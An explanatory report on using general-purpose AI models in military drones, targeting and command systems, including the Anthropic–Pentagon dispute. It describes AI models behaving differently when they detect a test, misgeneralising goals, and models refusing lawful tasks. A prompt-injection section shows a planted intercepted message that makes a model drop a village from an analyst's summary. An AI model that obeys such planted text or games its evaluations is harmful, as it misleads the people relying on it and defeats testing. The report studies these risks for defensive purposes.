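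A model that answers every four seconds is too slow to steer a drone into a moving truck, but it could decide whether the drone should turn back in strong wind. Some tasks allow even more time. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) describes software that checks and corrects written descriptions of aerial photos in under a second per image, which is fast enough for most surveillance.

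Memory is the other limit. A model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, usually take two bytes each, so a model with 8 billion of them needs 16 GB just to store them. The captioning study measured about 19 GB for a model of that size. Engineers can store each parameter in half a byte, which cuts the 16 GB to 4 GB but may make the model less accurate. Narrow models also perform worse when engineers shrink them. According to Steckler, the best object detectors for small onboard computers perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

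GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* (late 2026) concludes that general-purpose models cannot yet match human drone operators. Small models respond quickly but cannot handle many of the complex decisions a battlefield requires. Large models can, but they have not proved reliable under changing conditions and are too slow for many drone tasks.

An army could run the large model on a computer on the ground. Most research on language-guided drones does this, according to the survey *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026). But the drone then again needs a link, which an enemy can jam. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (2026), Daniels advises American forces to assume poor or no connectivity in most future operations.

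Engineers can also divide the work between a language model and a simple, fast program. In the simulations in *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models* (2026), large models on limited hardware responded so late that the drone hovered in place and drifted. The study recommends that the fast program keep the drone stable while the language model resolves ambiguities in the mission.

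The American start-up Scout AI has tested a layered design with live explosives. According to Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the attack and directed models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and its drones, and one drone destroyed an unarmed truck. The company claims that its software can work around obstacles its code does not cover, according to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*. One demonstration on a closed range is weak evidence for that, and Scout AI itself expects the system to take at least another year to be ready.

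Choosing a target does not necessarily require a large model. In January 2026 a Swedish test drone running a small Scaleout model found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. People had set the limits of the mission, and a pilot stood by.

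### When today's best models might fit

GovAI expects that systems as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. It assumes that drone hardware limits stay roughly the same and that developers keep shrinking models at the current rate.

How soon a large model could fit on a drone depends heavily on that rate. In a hypothetical case where the model needs 800 GB and the drone has 16 GB, the model has to become 50 times smaller, which means halving in size about 5.6 times. That would take one year if the required size halves every 2.1 months, and three years if it halves every 6.4 months.

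GovAI points out that the model would have to fit on the drone, respond quickly enough and do the task well. The companies that make the best models may also refuse to put them on weapons, since anyone who recovers a wreck could try to copy the model. Open-weight models avoid that problem, but the best ones are Chinese. GovAI therefore advises the United States to keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future.

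General-purpose models could improve drones sooner by helping engineers on the ground. GovAI suggests that AI companies give vetted defence firms access to coding tools with fewer restrictions, so they can build models for drones faster. If this cut the time to repair a recogniser from 20 days to 10, and the enemy still needed 40 days to find each new countermeasure, the recogniser would be exposed 20 percent of the time instead of 33 percent.

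### Language models in planning and targeting

The largest known military use of language models in 2026 is in processing targets, not steering weapons. Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, originally relied on narrow image recognition. Steckler cites a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official who said that image recognition raised the number of targets processed from under 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, raised the number to 5,000.

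These are processing rates, and the number of strikes was much lower. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, about 340 a day. Higher rates still leave people less time to check each target. If 20 reviewers are on duty at all times, each has about 29 minutes per target at 1,000 a day, but less than six minutes at 5,000.

War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes an alleged failure of such checking. An American strike in Iran hit a school, reportedly after an algorithm identified the target from outdated data and nobody caught the error. It is unclear whether a language model was involved. The article also reports that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. No person could have stopped that attack, whereas people still act on the lists that a targeting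 system produces.

The next step is agents, which are models that use tools and memory to carry out a series of actions towards a goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

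A $100 million Pentagon competition for voice-controlled drone swarms brings language models closer to weapons. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials wanted generative AI only to translate commands, not to control the drones' behaviour. OpenAI limited its part to functions such as voice control and excluded target selection.

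Other countries can build similar tools without American companies. Russia already adapts open-weight models for military use. Anthropic found that the Chinese open-weight models it tested were less capable than the best models but showed a "concerning ability" to identify and target adversaries.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the data it works on as one stream of text. Developers can mark the instructions, but the model is only trained to follow those marks, and its design doesn't guarantee that it will.

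Suppose an analyst asks a model to list every mention of fuel trucks in 500 intercepted messages. The enemy wrote one of those messages to be intercepted. It says that all messages about a certain village are duplicates and that any summary should omit them. If the model complies, the analyst gets a list that looks complete but leaves out the village, and the enemy has done this without breaking into a computer. If the model is an agent, planted text might also cause it to forward a file or redirect a reconnaissance drone.

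Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, points out that in such an attack the commander's order is authentic and only the model's interpretation of it has changed. Checking who sent the order therefore does not help. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often such attacks work.

Tests of commercial software give some idea. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that planted instructions succeeded in 23.6 percent of its attacks on a version of Claude that operates a web browser, and in 11.2 percent after it added defences. An enemy can try more than once. If each of 20 planted messages has an independent 11.2 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is

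1 − 0.888²⁰ ≈ 91 percent

Even if each message had only a 1 percent chance of succeeding, 300 independent attempts would give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a defence that stops one message will probably stop similar ones.

Published defences have also done worse against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 of them and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but those tests, like the original tests of the repaired versions of KataGo, used attacks that did not adapt to the defence.

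A more promising approach limits what a deceived model can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. Another model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools, and ordinary software checks where each piece of data may go. The system completed 77 percent of tasks in a standard benchmark with guaranteed security, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system.

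That guarantee covers actions, so it could stop planted text from redirecting a drone. The model that reads the messages could still leave out the village or accept a false report that tanks are moving north. These tests did not involve military systems, and newer models may resist such attacks better. But armed forces have little reason to publish results from their own tests.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

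Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the best models then available were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

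Pentagon officials also questioned Claude's reliability after Anthropic raised concerns about its use in a military operation. They doubted whether it would work as expected during operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in department work.

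Anthropic challenged the decision under two laws. A federal court in California ruled in its favour in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security tasks, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

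The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

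The exclusion was still in force in late November. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*), and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). RedState's account of the case instead lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permits.

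The ruling mainly concerned whether a supplier's restrictions can count as a supply-chain risk, and it does not settle whether Claude could reliably control a weapon. The majority also rejected Anthropic's arguments that the Pentagon had other reasonable options and had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. Both sides' worries about reliability are reasonable. A commander needs a model that makes few mistakes and does not unexpectedly refuse a lawful task. A narrow tracker has no usage policy and cannot refuse in this way. An enemy might also exploit a general-purpose model's refusals by planting text that makes a legitimate task look forbidden.

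### Testing an open-ended task

A tester can show a truck recogniser 300 trucks and count the misses. An agent told to find the enemy's ammunition depots has no such fixed task, because it decides which databases to search, what to search for next and what to record. If it has ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible paths. Errors can also accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and never corrects a mistake, completes 50 steps without error only about 60 percent of the time.

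Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and found that testers generally assume they can specify what a system may do, that it will keep behaving the same way, that parts tested separately will work together, and that a person can supervise the result. Agents make all of these assumptions less reliable, so a test can follow every rule and still be poor evidence of how an agent will behave in use.

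An agent with memory can start behaving differently after testing even if nobody changes its software. For example, it might pass its tests on Monday, read a planted document on Tuesday and save a false conclusion in its notes. By Friday, it could be giving different advice because of that note. A rule that requires retesting after every software update would not trigger a retest here.

Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims. For instance, they could show that software outside the model stops the agent from adding to a strike list, and measure how much its answers vary when they repeat a task. Armies would also have to monitor the agent in service, set conditions under which its approval expires and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The review did not assess how well people can supervise such agents. This matters a great deal if a commander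 has only minutes to check each recommendation.

Sahoo proposes a test for part of that problem. Operators correct the agent and compare the change in its behaviour with the change they intended. In a hypothetical scenario, a commander tells a surveillance drone to ignore a false target. The drone acknowledges the order but shifts only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere, so it scores 0.4, below the proposed minimum of 0.6.

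CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) adds the risk of misalignment, in which a system learns to pursue something other than what its developers intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. A more capable agent with the same flaw would have reached the wrong place more efficiently. CNAS thinks war makes such flaws more likely to appear, because it produces situations that training did not cover, and an enemy tries to create more of them.

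Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. In certain evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in one, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more often. Suppose a model fails 1 percent of the time when it recognises a test and 5 percent otherwise. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, the measured failure rate is

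0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 percent

In service it would fail 5 percent of the time.

CNAS acknowledges that many of the experiments used contrived scenarios and that misbehaviour in real use has so far been less severe. A truck recogniser is far less likely to misbehave this way because it has no concept of a test, which is a good reason to choose a narrow model whenever it can do the job.

### Recognising a deception that nobody trained for

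The best argument for a broader model is that it might recognise a trick its developers never thought of. A detector trained on green trucks may miss one with white stripes. A vision-language model has probably learned from pictures of painted buses, circus trucks and zebras, so it might still recognise the truck. It could also compare a howitzer with its surroundings, as a careful pilot would.

There is little direct evidence that this works in combat. Steckler writes that systems combining pictures with language-based reasoning remain largely confined to simulations and demonstrations. No public test seems to have compared such a model with a narrow detector on military decoys that were new to both. Broader models also make their own mistakes, such as describing things that are not in the picture, which the captioning study tries to correct.

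General-purpose models can also be fooled by writing. In 2021 OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and their image model CLIP classified it as an iPod. Later models may handle that example correctly, but an enemy could try painting the word "ambulance" or an instruction on the roof of a truck. A narrow detector that cannot read would not be affected by the meaning of the words.

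A broader model could still be useful as a second check before launch, when an army has reconnaissance pictures, a large computer and several minutes. Suppose a narrow detector reports 100 howitzers, of which 40 are plywood. The broader model rejects half of the decoys and, by mistake, a tenth of the real guns. The army then attacks 54 real guns and 20 decoys:

without the check: 60 / 100 = 60 percent of attacks on real guns

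with the check: 54 / 74 ≈ 73 percent

The model saves 26 drones but spares six real guns. The share of attacks aimed at real guns rises whenever the model rejects a higher proportion of decoys than of real guns, but an army with plenty of drones might still prefer to attack all 100 targets. To find out whether a model is good enough, testers would need decoys its developers had never seen, and would have to count both the decoys and the real guns it rejects.
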